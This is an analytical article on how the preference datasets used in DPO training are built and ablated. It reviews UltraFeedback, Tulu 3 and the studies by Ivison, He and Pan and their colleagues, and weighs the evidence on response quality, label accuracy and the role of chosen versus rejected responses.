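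For its version of the dataset, Argilla averages the four aspect scores, takes the response with the highest average as chosen, and draws the rejected response at random from the lower-scoring ones. Both versions contain about 61,000 training pairs, one for each prompt that remains after cleaning.

Averaging also hides disagreements between the aspects. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and instruction-following but 3 for truthfulness and honesty, while another scores 3 for helpfulness and 4 for everything else. The first becomes the chosen response because its average is higher, 4.0 against 3.75. A developer who cared most about truthfulness would choose the second. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 paper on UltraFeedback's labels, makes the same point about conflicts between helpfulness and safety, where a single label can mark only one response as better.

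### Fourteen datasets and one model

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared UltraFeedback with other datasets by training the same model on each with DPO. There were 14 datasets, counting UltraFeedback twice, once with each kind of score. The model was the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, which is based on Llama 2. They tested each trained model on 11 benchmarks covering factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following.

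| Training data | Pairs | Instruction-following | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, aspect scores | 60,908 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | 60,908 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH | 158,530 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | 34,269 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

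(A selection of the datasets.)

UltraFeedback came first by a clear margin, although several of the other datasets were larger. Chatbot Arena's low average comes mostly from safety, where the score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. On instruction-following, its volunteers' votes did almost as well as UltraFeedback.

Ivison and colleagues concluded that the quality of the preferences, meaning which responses are chosen and which are rejected, matters more than the quality of the responses. They noted that the two datasets built by averaging aspect scores, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, did as well as or better than much larger ones. HelpSteer, for example, matched HH with about one-seventeenth as many pairs.

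HelpSteer and HH have different prompts, responses and annotators, so their similar averages can't show what aspect scores contribute. In this comparison, only the two versions of UltraFeedback share the same prompts, response pool and annotator. Their averages differ by 0.7 points, a small part of the 4.2-point gain over the SFT model. Even this difference doesn't isolate the effect of label accuracy, because changing the kind of score can also change which responses are picked from the pool.

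### Strong, middle and weak responses

The conclusion about response quality rests mainly on a smaller experiment in the paper's appendix. Ivison and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback's 17 models into three groups by the average aspect score of their answers. GPT-4 (4.50 out of 5) and GPT-3.5 (4.48) were in the strong group, and Pythia-12B (2.60) and Falcon-40B (2.57) were in the weak one. For each group, they trained Tülu 2 on 10,000 pairs of answers written by that group's models. The chosen answer in each pair was the group's highest-scoring answer to the prompt, and the rejected answer was a random lower-scoring one from the same group.

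| Training data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Instruction-following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Strong models' answers | 10,000 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 57.3 |
| Middle models' answers | 10,000 | 60.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Weak models' answers | 10,000 | 60.5 | 46.2 | 57.5 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Answers from GPT-4 and similarly strong models were no better as training data than answers from much weaker models. Ivison and colleagues call this surprising and infer that GPT-4's preference labels matter more than the strength of the models that generated the answers.

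The first half of that inference doesn't follow from the experiment. GPT-4 labelled all three groups, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse Tülu 2 would have become with a less accurate annotator. At most, it shows that the strength of the responding models mattered little in this setting.

Even that weaker claim needs caution, because the three subsets raised the average by only 0.5, 1.3 and 0.7 points, and random variation between training runs could account for much of the difference. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a later generation of the same models, gives a rough idea of how large that variation can be. Repeating the SFT of an 8-billion-parameter model with five random seeds gave averages between 59.8 and 60.1, and three seeds with a 70-billion-parameter model gave averages between 70.0 and 72.6.

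The subsets also changed the quality gap within each pair. Each prompt has answers from only four of the 17 models, so a prompt with at least two answers from one group usually has exactly two. The full dataset pairs the best of four answers with one of the others, while the subsets mostly pair the better of two answers with the worse. In the strong group, the two answers were probably close in quality, since the best models averaged near the top of the scale. Close pairs give a weaker signal and less accurate labels, which may have offset some of the benefit of better answers.

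Ivison and colleagues also trained on prompts from one source at a time and concluded that the choice of prompts matters more than the choice of models. The averages ranged from 56.7 for TruthfulQA to 58.9 for FLAN, but TruthfulQA had only 811 pairs and FLAN had more than 20,000. Among sources of similar size, UltraChat (58.6) and Evol-Instruct (58.1) differed by half a point, and FLAN and ShareGPT (57.9) by one point. These gaps are similar to the largest difference between the three groups of models, 0.8 points, so the experiment doesn't clearly support ranking prompts above models.

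### A better annotator also picks better responses

As with the careless annotator described earlier, scoring errors can keep the best responses out of the data. To estimate the size of this effect, suppose the true quality of the four answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution. The best of the four is then, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. If the annotator's scores have a correlation $\rho$ with true quality (and the two are jointly normal), the answer with the highest score is on average only

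$$1.03\,\rho$$

standard deviations above the mean. An annotator with $\rho = 0.9$ picks chosen responses that are 0.93 standard deviations above the mean, while one with $\rho = 0.6$ picks chosen responses that are 0.62 above it. The average gap between the chosen response and a random one of the other three also shrinks, from 1.24 to 0.82 standard deviations.

Cui and colleagues measured how much selecting among a model's answers improves its win rate without further training. Their model UltraLM-13B won 76.5% of comparisons with text-davinci-003 on the original AlpacaEval when it gave a single answer. The win rate rose to 84.6% when a reward model trained partly on UltraFeedback picked the better of two answers, and to 91.5% when it picked the best of sixteen.

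Ivison and colleagues say that the choice of chosen and rejected responses matters most. That choice therefore covers both which responses make up the pair and which of them is labeled "chosen". Their experiments don't separate the two.

### Changing the annotator and its instructions

He and colleagues varied one part of the pipeline at a time, starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. For each prompt, they collected four answers from this model and four from others in a pool of 17 open models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored the answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained the 8B model with DPO on 30,000 pairs in each run.

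For the annotator comparison, two models scored four answers to each prompt. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B is a reward model that outputs a number directly, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is a chat model that writes its score as text. RewardBench tests whether a model gives the better of two responses a higher score. At the time, Skywork ranked first on it with 94.3%, and Llama ranked 40th with 84.0%. The model trained on pairs from Llama's scores still did better on every benchmark, by an average of 1.4 points.

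He and colleagues suggest that RewardBench undervalues annotators that write their scores as text. This is plausible, since accuracy on RewardBench's pairs may not carry over to answers from other models on other prompts. The result doesn't show that less accurate labels are better, because nobody measured how accurate either annotator's labels were on the training pairs, and the two sets of pairs could contain different responses.

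The instructions given to Llama mattered more than the choice between the two annotators. The simplest prompt asked for a score for one answer, with no guidelines or explanation, and led to an average of 43.5. Asking Llama to score two answers side by side lowered the average to 41.5. Adding general guidelines, explanations or both gave averages between 41.2 and 41.8, and adding a checklist of questions written for each prompt gave 40.3. The SFT model scored 34.0.

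This seems to contradict the UltraFeedback results, where detailed scores did better than overall ones and GPT-4 saw all four answers together. The difference may come from how the researchers produced the details. He et al. had Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, write the checklists, so some of the questions may have been poor. UltraFeedback used the same four aspects throughout, and its overall scores contained the error that Argilla found. Neither set of results supports a general rule that more detailed annotation is better or worse.

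He and colleagues also compared ways of getting a score from Llama. Taking its single most likely score worked 1.9 points better than averaging five randomly sampled scores, and 1.4 points better than weighting every possible score by its probability. They attribute this to the consistency of the single score, but averaging should usually make a score more reliable. The single score may instead have done better because it left out the hardest pairs. Whole-number scores often tie, and a tie gives no label. Averaged scores seldom tie, so more pairs of nearly equal answers could enter the data, with labels little better than chance.

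### Changing the response pairs

For the experiments on responses, He and colleagues kept Llama and its simple prompt and changed the rule for building pairs.

| Property | Best setting | Advantage in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two scores | 2 or 3 | 1.3 over a gap of 1; 5.4 over a gap of 4 or more |
| Score of the chosen response | 8 or 9 | 9.4 over a score of 6 or less |
| Source of the responses | One from the trained model, one from another | 1.4 over other models only; 2.6 over the trained model only |

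Pairs with the widest score gaps between chosen and rejected responses performed worst, although their labels should be the most accurate. He et al. argue that such pairs are too easy and lead to overfitting. The low quality of the rejected responses may also contribute. On a scale from 0 to 9, a gap of 4 or more means that the rejected response scored at most 5, while the trained model's own answers averaged 6.7.

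The score of the chosen response had by far the largest effect. He and colleagues kept the distribution of score gaps the same, so the comparison is roughly like comparing pairs scored 9 and 7 with pairs scored 5 and 3. The difference of 9.4 points is as large as the whole gain from DPO in the experiment on annotation prompts. On ArenaHard alone, the difference was 17.1 points.

Some of this effect may come from the prompts. A pair whose chosen response scores 6 or less is more likely to come from a prompt so hard or nonsensical that every model answers it badly. ShareGPT contains damaged conversations. In one example from He and colleagues, the earlier replies to marketing questions are about lemon juice. A stricter test would compare high-scoring and low-scoring pairs from the same prompt.

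The result is still hard to reconcile with Ivison and colleagues' finding that answers from strong and weak models worked equally well. One difference is that Ivison and colleagues grouped answers by the model that wrote them, and even a weak model writes some good answers. For testing, He and colleagues relied mostly on chat benchmarks with a language model as judge, while Ivison and colleagues gave equal weight to categories such as factuality, which preference training hardly changed. On instruction-following alone, Ivison and colleagues' strong group did beat their weak group by 1.4 points, although the middle group beat both.

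The experiment on sources shows that good responses and accurate labels are not enough. In the best setting, each pair had one answer from the trained model and one from another model, and either could be the better one. He and colleagues also tried two variants with the same mixture of answers. The average over three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 23.4 when the trained model's answer was always chosen, and to 15.9 when it was always rejected. The SFT model averaged 16.9 on the same benchmarks, so always rejecting the trained model's answer was slightly worse than no preference training.

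In both variants the chosen responses had high scores and the rejected ones had low scores, so the labels were right by the annotator's standard. But each answer's source now predicted its label perfectly, so the model could reduce its loss by learning to recognize its own style, without learning anything about quality. He and colleagues add that always rejecting the model's own answers makes DPO lower the probability of everything the model normally writes, which would explain why the second variant did so much worse.

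### Can gains added in sequence be ranked?

He and colleagues finally combined their best settings, adding one at a time and keeping the dataset at 14,000 pairs.

| Change, in the order added | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on answers scored two at a time | 40.37 | – |
| Score one answer at a time | 42.15 | 1.78 |
| Prefer moderate gaps | 42.60 | 0.45 |
| Prefer higher-scoring responses | 43.96 | 1.36 |
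| Pair the model's own answers with others | 44.61 | 0.65 |
| Prefer prompts with similar scores across answers | 45.68 | 1.07 |

The gains total 5.31 points: 2.46 from response pairs, 1.78 from annotation and 1.07 from prompts. These figures don't establish that response pairs matter most, because their gain combines three changes, while the annotation gain came from one change, the largest single step.

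The gains also depend on the order in which the changes are added. If two changes remove many of the same bad pairs, the shared gain is counted under whichever comes first. The last step keeps prompts whose answers have low score variance, and so are similar in quality, which rules out many of the wide gaps that the second step had already reduced. If prompt selection had come first, choosing moderate gaps would probably have added even less than 0.45. Ranking the three components fairly would require training on all eight combinations of old and new settings and averaging each component's gain over the six possible orders.

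The experiments also started with a capable annotator and a pool that already contained good answers from models such as Llama-3.1-70B. The annotation step changed only the annotator's prompt, so the 1.78-point gain doesn't measure how much accurate labels improve results over poor ones. A developer who starts with careless annotators or weak models could see quite different gains. Together, the refinements added less than the 6.3 points that DPO with the original data gained over the SFT model.

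### The Tülu 3 ablations

*Tulu 3* updated UltraFeedback's pipeline with newer models in the pool and GPT-4o as annotator. It kept the four aspects and Argilla's way of building pairs. For training, it used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response.

One ablation, run to choose an annotator, had five models score the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each resulting set of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 57.3 over 12 benchmarks, compared with 57.2 for Llama 3.1 405B, 57.0 for GPT-4 Turbo, 56.9 for GPT-4o mini and 56.6 for Llama 3.1 70B. The differences are too small to rank the annotators, and GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, did nearly as well as the best.

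Training settings mattered far more. With UltraFeedback as the training data, the same length-normalized method produced averages between 46.8 and 57.3, depending on $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of epochs. Most settings gave no improvement over the initial SFT model, which scored 55.7. An ablation with badly chosen settings could easily miss a real difference between datasets.

More labels on the same responses didn't help either. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, which can form up to six pairs. Using more of these pairs increased the dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs, but the average benchmark score stayed about the same and scores on some benchmarks fell slightly. Adding pairs with new prompts did improve the trained model.

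*Tulu 3* compared pairs written entirely by other models with pairs in which one response came from its own SFT model. Including the SFT model's responses improved the average. He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the source of responses. *Tulu 3* calls the second kind of data strictly on-policy, although one response in each pair came from another model.

In two further comparisons, the developers took the prompts from UltraFeedback and two other datasets and used their own pipeline to generate both new responses and new labels. The new versions trained better models than the originals. For UltraFeedback, better responses are the more likely reason, since switching between strong annotators made little difference in the other experiment. But that experiment did not include the version of GPT-4 that made the original labels in 2023.

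Their best mixture of data also beat UltraFeedback, by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 points for the 70B model. The developers suggest that UltraFeedback limited the 70B model's performance because most of its responses came from less capable models. This explanation is a guess, since the mixture was also more than four times as large as UltraFeedback and had different prompts.

One experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of label accuracy. The developers created more than 66,000 pairs for prompts with checkable constraints, such as a required length, and used a program to verify that the chosen response met them, which it did in only about 26,000 pairs. Many of the other labels may still have been right, since a chosen response can break a constraint and still be better than the rejected one. Adding only the verified pairs raised the score on IFEval, a test of such constraints,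 by one point and slightly lowered the overall average.

Another set of about 20,000 pairs raised the IFEval score much more. For these, GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint, and the answer to the rewritten prompt became the rejected response to the original. The rejected response broke a known constraint and the chosen response was meant to satisfy all of them, so the label is reliable, and the two responses are probably similar in quality otherwise. The verified pairs used different prompts, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that preference pairs are more useful for training when the two responses differ mainly in the property the developer wants to improve.

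### Crossing annotators with responses

An experiment could separate the effects of response quality and label accuracy by having an accurate and an inaccurate annotator label the same two sets of response pairs, one with good responses and one with poor ones. Training a model on each of the four combinations would show how much each factor adds and whether accurate labels matter more when the responses are poor.

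He and colleagues partly tested this by repeating their experiments with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as annotator instead of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Moderate gaps, high scores for the chosen response and pairs that included one of the trained model's own answers again worked best, so these findings don't depend on the quirks of one annotator. With the simple scoring prompt, the trained model averaged 43.42 with Qwen and 43.45 with Llama. The test is only partial because the two annotators perform similarly on RewardBench (82.3% and 84.0%) and each selected its own pairs from the pool.

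These results and those in *Tulu 3* indicate that a developer who already uses a strong language model as annotator gains little by switching to another. This fits the flip experiments, in which a few more errors did little harm while most labels were right. Neither study included an annotator model that was bad at the task, so the results don't show that label accuracy is unimportant.

Both studies also find that including the trained model's own answers helps. The evidence from He and colleagues that response quality matters is stronger than the evidence against it from Ivison and colleagues, since it shows a much larger effect with the gaps held fixed. But He and colleagues used an annotator's scores to find the good responses, so the 2.46 points they credit to response pairs depend partly on accurate annotation. Similarly, the 1.78 points for annotation may come partly from better responses.

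## Does a better chosen response make a better model?

He and colleagues found that pairs with high-scoring chosen responses trained a much better model than pairs with low-scoring ones, but some of the difference may have come from the prompts. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, avoided this problem by comparing better and worse responses to the same prompts. They conclude that how well DPO works depends largely on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on the quality of the rejected ones. Their experiments support this for chat, but less clearly for other skills, and their mathematical argument is weaker than their experiments.

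### The model that minimizes the DPO loss

Take a single prompt. Let $\pi_c(y)$ be the probability that the chosen response in a pair is $y$, and $\pi_r(y)$ the probability that the rejected response is $y$. Pan and colleagues assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from these distributions. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, a pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected then occurs with probability $\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)$, and the opposite pair with probability $\pi_c(b)\,\pi_r(a)$. The odds that a label favours $a$ over $b$ are therefore

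$$\frac{\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)}{\pi_c(b)\,\pi_r(a)} = \frac{\pi_c(a)/\pi_r(a)}{\pi_c(b)/\pi_r(b)}.$$

A model that fits the labels as well as DPO allows has a margin equal to the logarithm of these odds. The margin is $\beta\,[h(a) - h(b)]$, where $h$ is the log-ratio between the trained model and the starting model. So $\beta\,h(y)$ must equal $\log(\pi_c(y)/\pi_r(y))$ plus a constant that is the same for every response, which gives

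$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Pan and colleagues reach the same formula by setting the derivative of the loss to zero, which does not require the Bradley-Terry model to be true.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with qualities of 9, 7 and 3.

| | Quality 9 | Quality 7 | Quality 3 | Average quality |
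|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 6.2 |
| Chosen responses | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 7.6 |
| Rejected responses | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 5.2 |
| Chosen ÷ rejected | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | – |
| DPO optimum, $\beta = 1$ | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 8.1 |
| DPO optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 8.8 |

For $\beta = 1$, multiplying the starting probabilities by the ratios gives 1.00, 0.50 and 0.06. Dividing these by their sum, 1.56, gives the probabilities in the table. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Pan and colleagues used, the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power, so the model would almost always write the best response.

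Pan and colleagues infer from the formula that the quality of the chosen responses limits the quality of the trained model. They point out that if $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the starting model, the optimum is exactly the distribution of chosen responses. But in the example, the trained model is better than the average chosen response at both values of $\beta$. The formula favours any kind of response that is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, even if it is rare in both.

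Chosen responses also have no special role in the formula, since doubling a response's share among them has the same effect as halving its share among the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues argue that two sets of rejected responses can lead to similar models if they differ only where chosen responses are rare, because the ratios for good responses stay about the same. But the ratios for bad responses can change a lot. If the rejected shares in the example become 0.10, 0.88 and 0.02 and the chosen shares stay as they are, the ratio for the worst response rises from 0.2 to 5. With $\beta = 1$, the model then writes that response 55% of the time, and its average quality falls to 5.5, below that of the starting model.

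The labels have also become less accurate. In pairs with the 7 and the 3, the 3 is marked as chosen in 92% of cases, up from 17%. When the two responses are drawn independently, their distributions alone determine how often each label is wrong, so the formula cannot separate response quality from label accuracy. A real annotator compares two responses before choosing one, so the chosen and rejected responses are no longer independent draws and the formula may not hold.

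### Responses that no pair contains

Pan and colleagues also prove that a step of DPO training leaves the probability of an excellent response unchanged if that response appears in none of the comparisons. They advise developers to make sure their data include excellent responses.

The proof assumes that training can adjust the log-ratio of each response independently. In a language model, all responses depend on the same parameters, so training on one response changes the probabilities of others. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to as much as 39.4%. If the theorem applied to real models, DPO could not have improved answers to these new prompts, because no training pair contains a response to them.

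The theorem has a problem even without shared parameters, since probabilities must sum to one. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 0.10, the rejected one 0.40, and all others together 0.50. If an update multiplies the chosen response's probability by $e$ and divides the rejected one's by $e$, the total becomes 0.92. Rescaling the total to one raises the combined probability of the other responses to 0.54.

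Experiments have found such shifts. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) tested a small network with eight prompts and eight possible responses, trained on pairs that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. In *Rethinking DPO* (2025), Cho, Oh and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. The chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, so probability must have moved to responses outside the data.

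*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that, with few labels per prompt, some models that minimize the DPO loss put nearly all their probability on responses that never appear in training. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) partly defends DPO on the grounds that it cannot give any probability to a response that had none at the start. This is little protection in practice, because language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

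Moving probability to unseen responses can also be useful. *C2-DPO* (2025) reports that models usually performed best when some of these responses became more probable. A model can therefore learn to write good answers that are missing from its training data, although the DPO loss does not ensure that the responses that gain probability are good.

### Five responses to every prompt

For their main experiment, Pan and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, the same model that He and colleagues used. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and gathered responses from the original dataset, the version made for *Tulu 3*, and Mistral-family models. They scored the responses with a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. For each prompt, they kept five responses, which they called best, high, medium, low and worst. The average scores were −0.93, −3.22, −4.18, −4.90 and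 −8.54, respectively.

They then trained the model with DPO for two epochs on different combinations of these responses. Besides AlpacaEval 2, they tested it on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects), IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints), TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Most scores are averages of three runs with different random seeds.

| Chosen | Rejected | Score gap | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
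|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
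| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |

Improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5% when the worst response was always rejected. When the best response was always chosen, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%, whichever response was rejected.

Improving the chosen response while keeping the rejected one fixed also widens the gap between them, here from 3.6 to 7.6, so part of the 10.7-point gain could come from the wider gap. That part is unlikely to be large, because training on best against low gave a win rate 8.7 points higher than training on low against worst, even though the gaps were almost the same.

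On UltraFeedback, scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval all rise steadily as the rejected response gets worse, although Pan and colleagues see no consistent trend. The effect on AlpacaEval 2 is small. Win rate rises about half a point for each point that the rejected response's reward score falls, compared with an effect of 2.7 points for the chosen response.

On other benchmarks, improving the chosen response has less of an advantage over worsening the rejected one, or none. Improving the chosen response from low to best quality raised the IFEval score by 0.9 points and the GSM8K score by 1.1, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst raised both by 1.4. The chosen response had the larger effect on MMLU (3.4 points against 2.3) and TruthfulQA (6.1 against 3.5). Differences of about a point may be chance, but these results do not support a general claim that the chosen response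 dominates.

Repeating the experiment with 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, gave a similar pattern on AlpacaEval 2. Better chosen responses raised the win rate from 15.2% to 20.9%, while changing the rejected response only moved it between 19.2% and 20.9%. But every combination of chosen and rejected responses lowered the score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, from its value of 74.3 before DPO. Better chosen responses made this drop smaller. When paired with the worst rejected responses, low-quality chosen responses lowered the score to 66.5, and the best ones lowered it to 72.3.

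### Holding the gap fixed

Pan and colleagues also built pairs from the original UltraFeedback responses to separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from that of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Four datasets combined high or low chosen quality with a large or small gap. Two more kept the chosen responses of an existing dataset but used different rejected ones.

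| Dataset | Score of chosen | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| Same chosen responses, gap narrowed | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| Low quality, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| High quality, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Same chosen responses, gap widened | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Low quality, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Higher-quality chosen responses raised the win rate by 8.7 points when the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses was large and by 7.1 points when it was small, with the gap held roughly constant in each comparison. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical raised the win rate by only 1.4 and 0.8 points.

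Pan and colleagues give a third comparison, in which a wider gap between the chosen and rejected responses adds 3.0 to 4.6 points. But the chosen responses in the large-gap datasets also scored 0.6 to 1.4 points higher, although their quality was supposed to be constant. The comparisons with identical chosen responses are therefore better evidence about the effect of the gap.

The changes in quality and in the gap differed in size, so their effects are easier to compare per point of reward score. Raising quality by one point adds 2.3 to 4.0 points of win rate, while widening the gap by one point adds 0.3 to 0.9. This comparison assumes that a point of reward score means the same at both ends of the scale, which nobody has checked. To raise the quality of the chosen responses while keeping the gap constant, Pan and colleagues also had to raise the quality of the rejected ones. The swaps suggest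 that improving the rejected responses had little effect of its own.

### When DPO becomes supervised fine-tuning

If the chosen response matters so much, developers might do just as well to discard the rejected response and train the model to imitate the chosen one. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO already nearly does this under certain conditions.

DPO updates the model's parameters in the direction

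$$\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r)\big],$$

where $u$ is the margin and $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is the direction that makes response $y$ more likely. Near the start of training $u$ is close to zero, so $\sigma(-u)$ is close to one half. Now suppose that the rejected response always comes from the current model. The average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over the model's own responses is zero, because the model cannot make all of its responses more likely at once. The rejected term then cancels on average. What remains is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c)$, which is the SFT update on the chosen response, multiplied by a constant.

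A more exact approximation of $\sigma$ adds a pull towards the starting model. Up to a constant factor, the loss becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_c)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its start. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pull has a weight of only 0.05.

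The result requires that the chosen responses come from a fixed source and that the current model generates new rejected responses throughout training, independently of the chosen ones. The margin $u$ must also be small. Pan and colleagues express this condition as a small $\beta$, but the margin also grows with the log-ratios. Even with $\beta = 0.1$, it can reach 1, at which point $\sigma(-u)$ has fallen from 0.50 to 0.27.

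Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of rejected responses, often from other models, so the rejected term does not cancel. Cho and colleagues argue that this term dominates the loss, which can keep falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, no matter how unlikely the chosen one becomes. They propose a loss that limits this effect by mixing the starting model's probability for the rejected response into the trained model's. On IFEval, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.2 with this loss and 25.3 with DPO, while a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 with this loss and 72.7 with DPO. Each result comes from a single run.

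This is compatible with the finding that the quality of the rejected responses matters little, since making a poor response less likely may affect the model in much the same way as making a mediocre one less likely. But it casts doubt on Pan and colleagues' explanation that DPO works by learning the characteristics of the chosen responses, because a model that becomes less likely to write those responses is not simply imitating them.

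To test their theorem, Pan and colleagues compared SFT on the best responses with DPO that used the same responses as chosen and the model's own responses as rejected. SFT and DPO reached win rates of 35.8% and 37.6% on UltraFeedback, and 18.7% and 19.0% on Open Assistant 2. Their scores on the other benchmarks differed by less than a point. DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, so the rejected responses may have helped slightly, but the researchers also used a higher learning rate for SFT.

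The SFT result is the best evidence for their view. SFT used no rejected responses, but it raised the win rate by 23.1 points on UltraFeedback, compared with 23.8 for DPO on pairs of the best and worst responses. The rejected responses did help with other skills. Ordinary DPO on those pairs scored 3.2 points higher than SFT on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA.

An earlier experiment found a larger difference between the two methods. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which uses a loss like DPO's, with answers from an SFT dataset as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on these SFT answers, one round of SPIN raised the average score on six benchmarks by 2.66 points and a second round raised it by another 1.32, while further epochs of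 SFT added no more than one point.

SPIN doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem, because a frozen copy of the model writes the rejected responses at the start of each round. The model also had much to learn from imitation in Pan and colleagues' SFT, which used new and mostly better responses. In the SPIN experiment, it had already seen the chosen responses, and most of what it could still gain probably came from learning how its own answers differed from them.

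### Mixing in the model's own responses

Pan and colleagues also replaced a tenth or a fifth of the pairs in two datasets with pairs that included a response by the SFT model. One dataset had the best responses as chosen and low-quality ones as rejected, and the other had medium-quality responses as chosen and the worst as rejected.

| Chosen responses | Pairs with the model's own response | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
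|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0% | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | 10% | 39.4 | 56.7 | 82.2 |
| Best | 20% | 39.2 | 56.4 | 81.9 |
| Medium | 0% | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Medium | 10% | 27.7 | 56.2 | 80.0 |
| Medium | 20% | 27.4 | 56.2 | 79.6 |

(For medium responses at 0%, Pan and colleagues' own table repeats the scores for low chosen responses, such as 25.8 on AlpacaEval 2. The scores here are the ones they give for medium responses in their main experiment.)

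The model's own responses raised the win rate by nearly five points when the other data were good, but by only about one point when the chosen responses were mediocre. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model's own responses amplify the benefit of good data but cannot make up for poor chosen responses. TruthfulQA scores, however, fell by about two points in both datasets.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the rejected responses. Pan and colleagues describe the model's own responses as rejected ones, and say that datasets of the same quality level share their chosen responses. But in their published algorithm, the SFT model writes eight responses to a prompt, and if the highest-scoring one beats the original, it becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. This would have improved some of the chosen responses too.

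If only rejected responses changed, the result counts against the claim that they matter little, because replacing a tenth of them with the model's own responses raised the win rate by 4.9 points. Replacing all of the low-quality ones with the worst ones raised it by only 2.0 points, so the source of a rejected response would then matter more than its quality.

### One reward model as the standard

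In all of these experiments, the "best" response is the one that the Skywork reward model scored highest. Skywork may share some preferences with GPT-4 Turbo, the judge used by AlpacaEval 2. That could explain why the chosen response has a much larger effect on that benchmark than on IFEval or GSM8K, which do not depend on a judge's preferences. The best responses may also have come more often from particular models, so some of the apparent effect of quality could come from differences in source or style.

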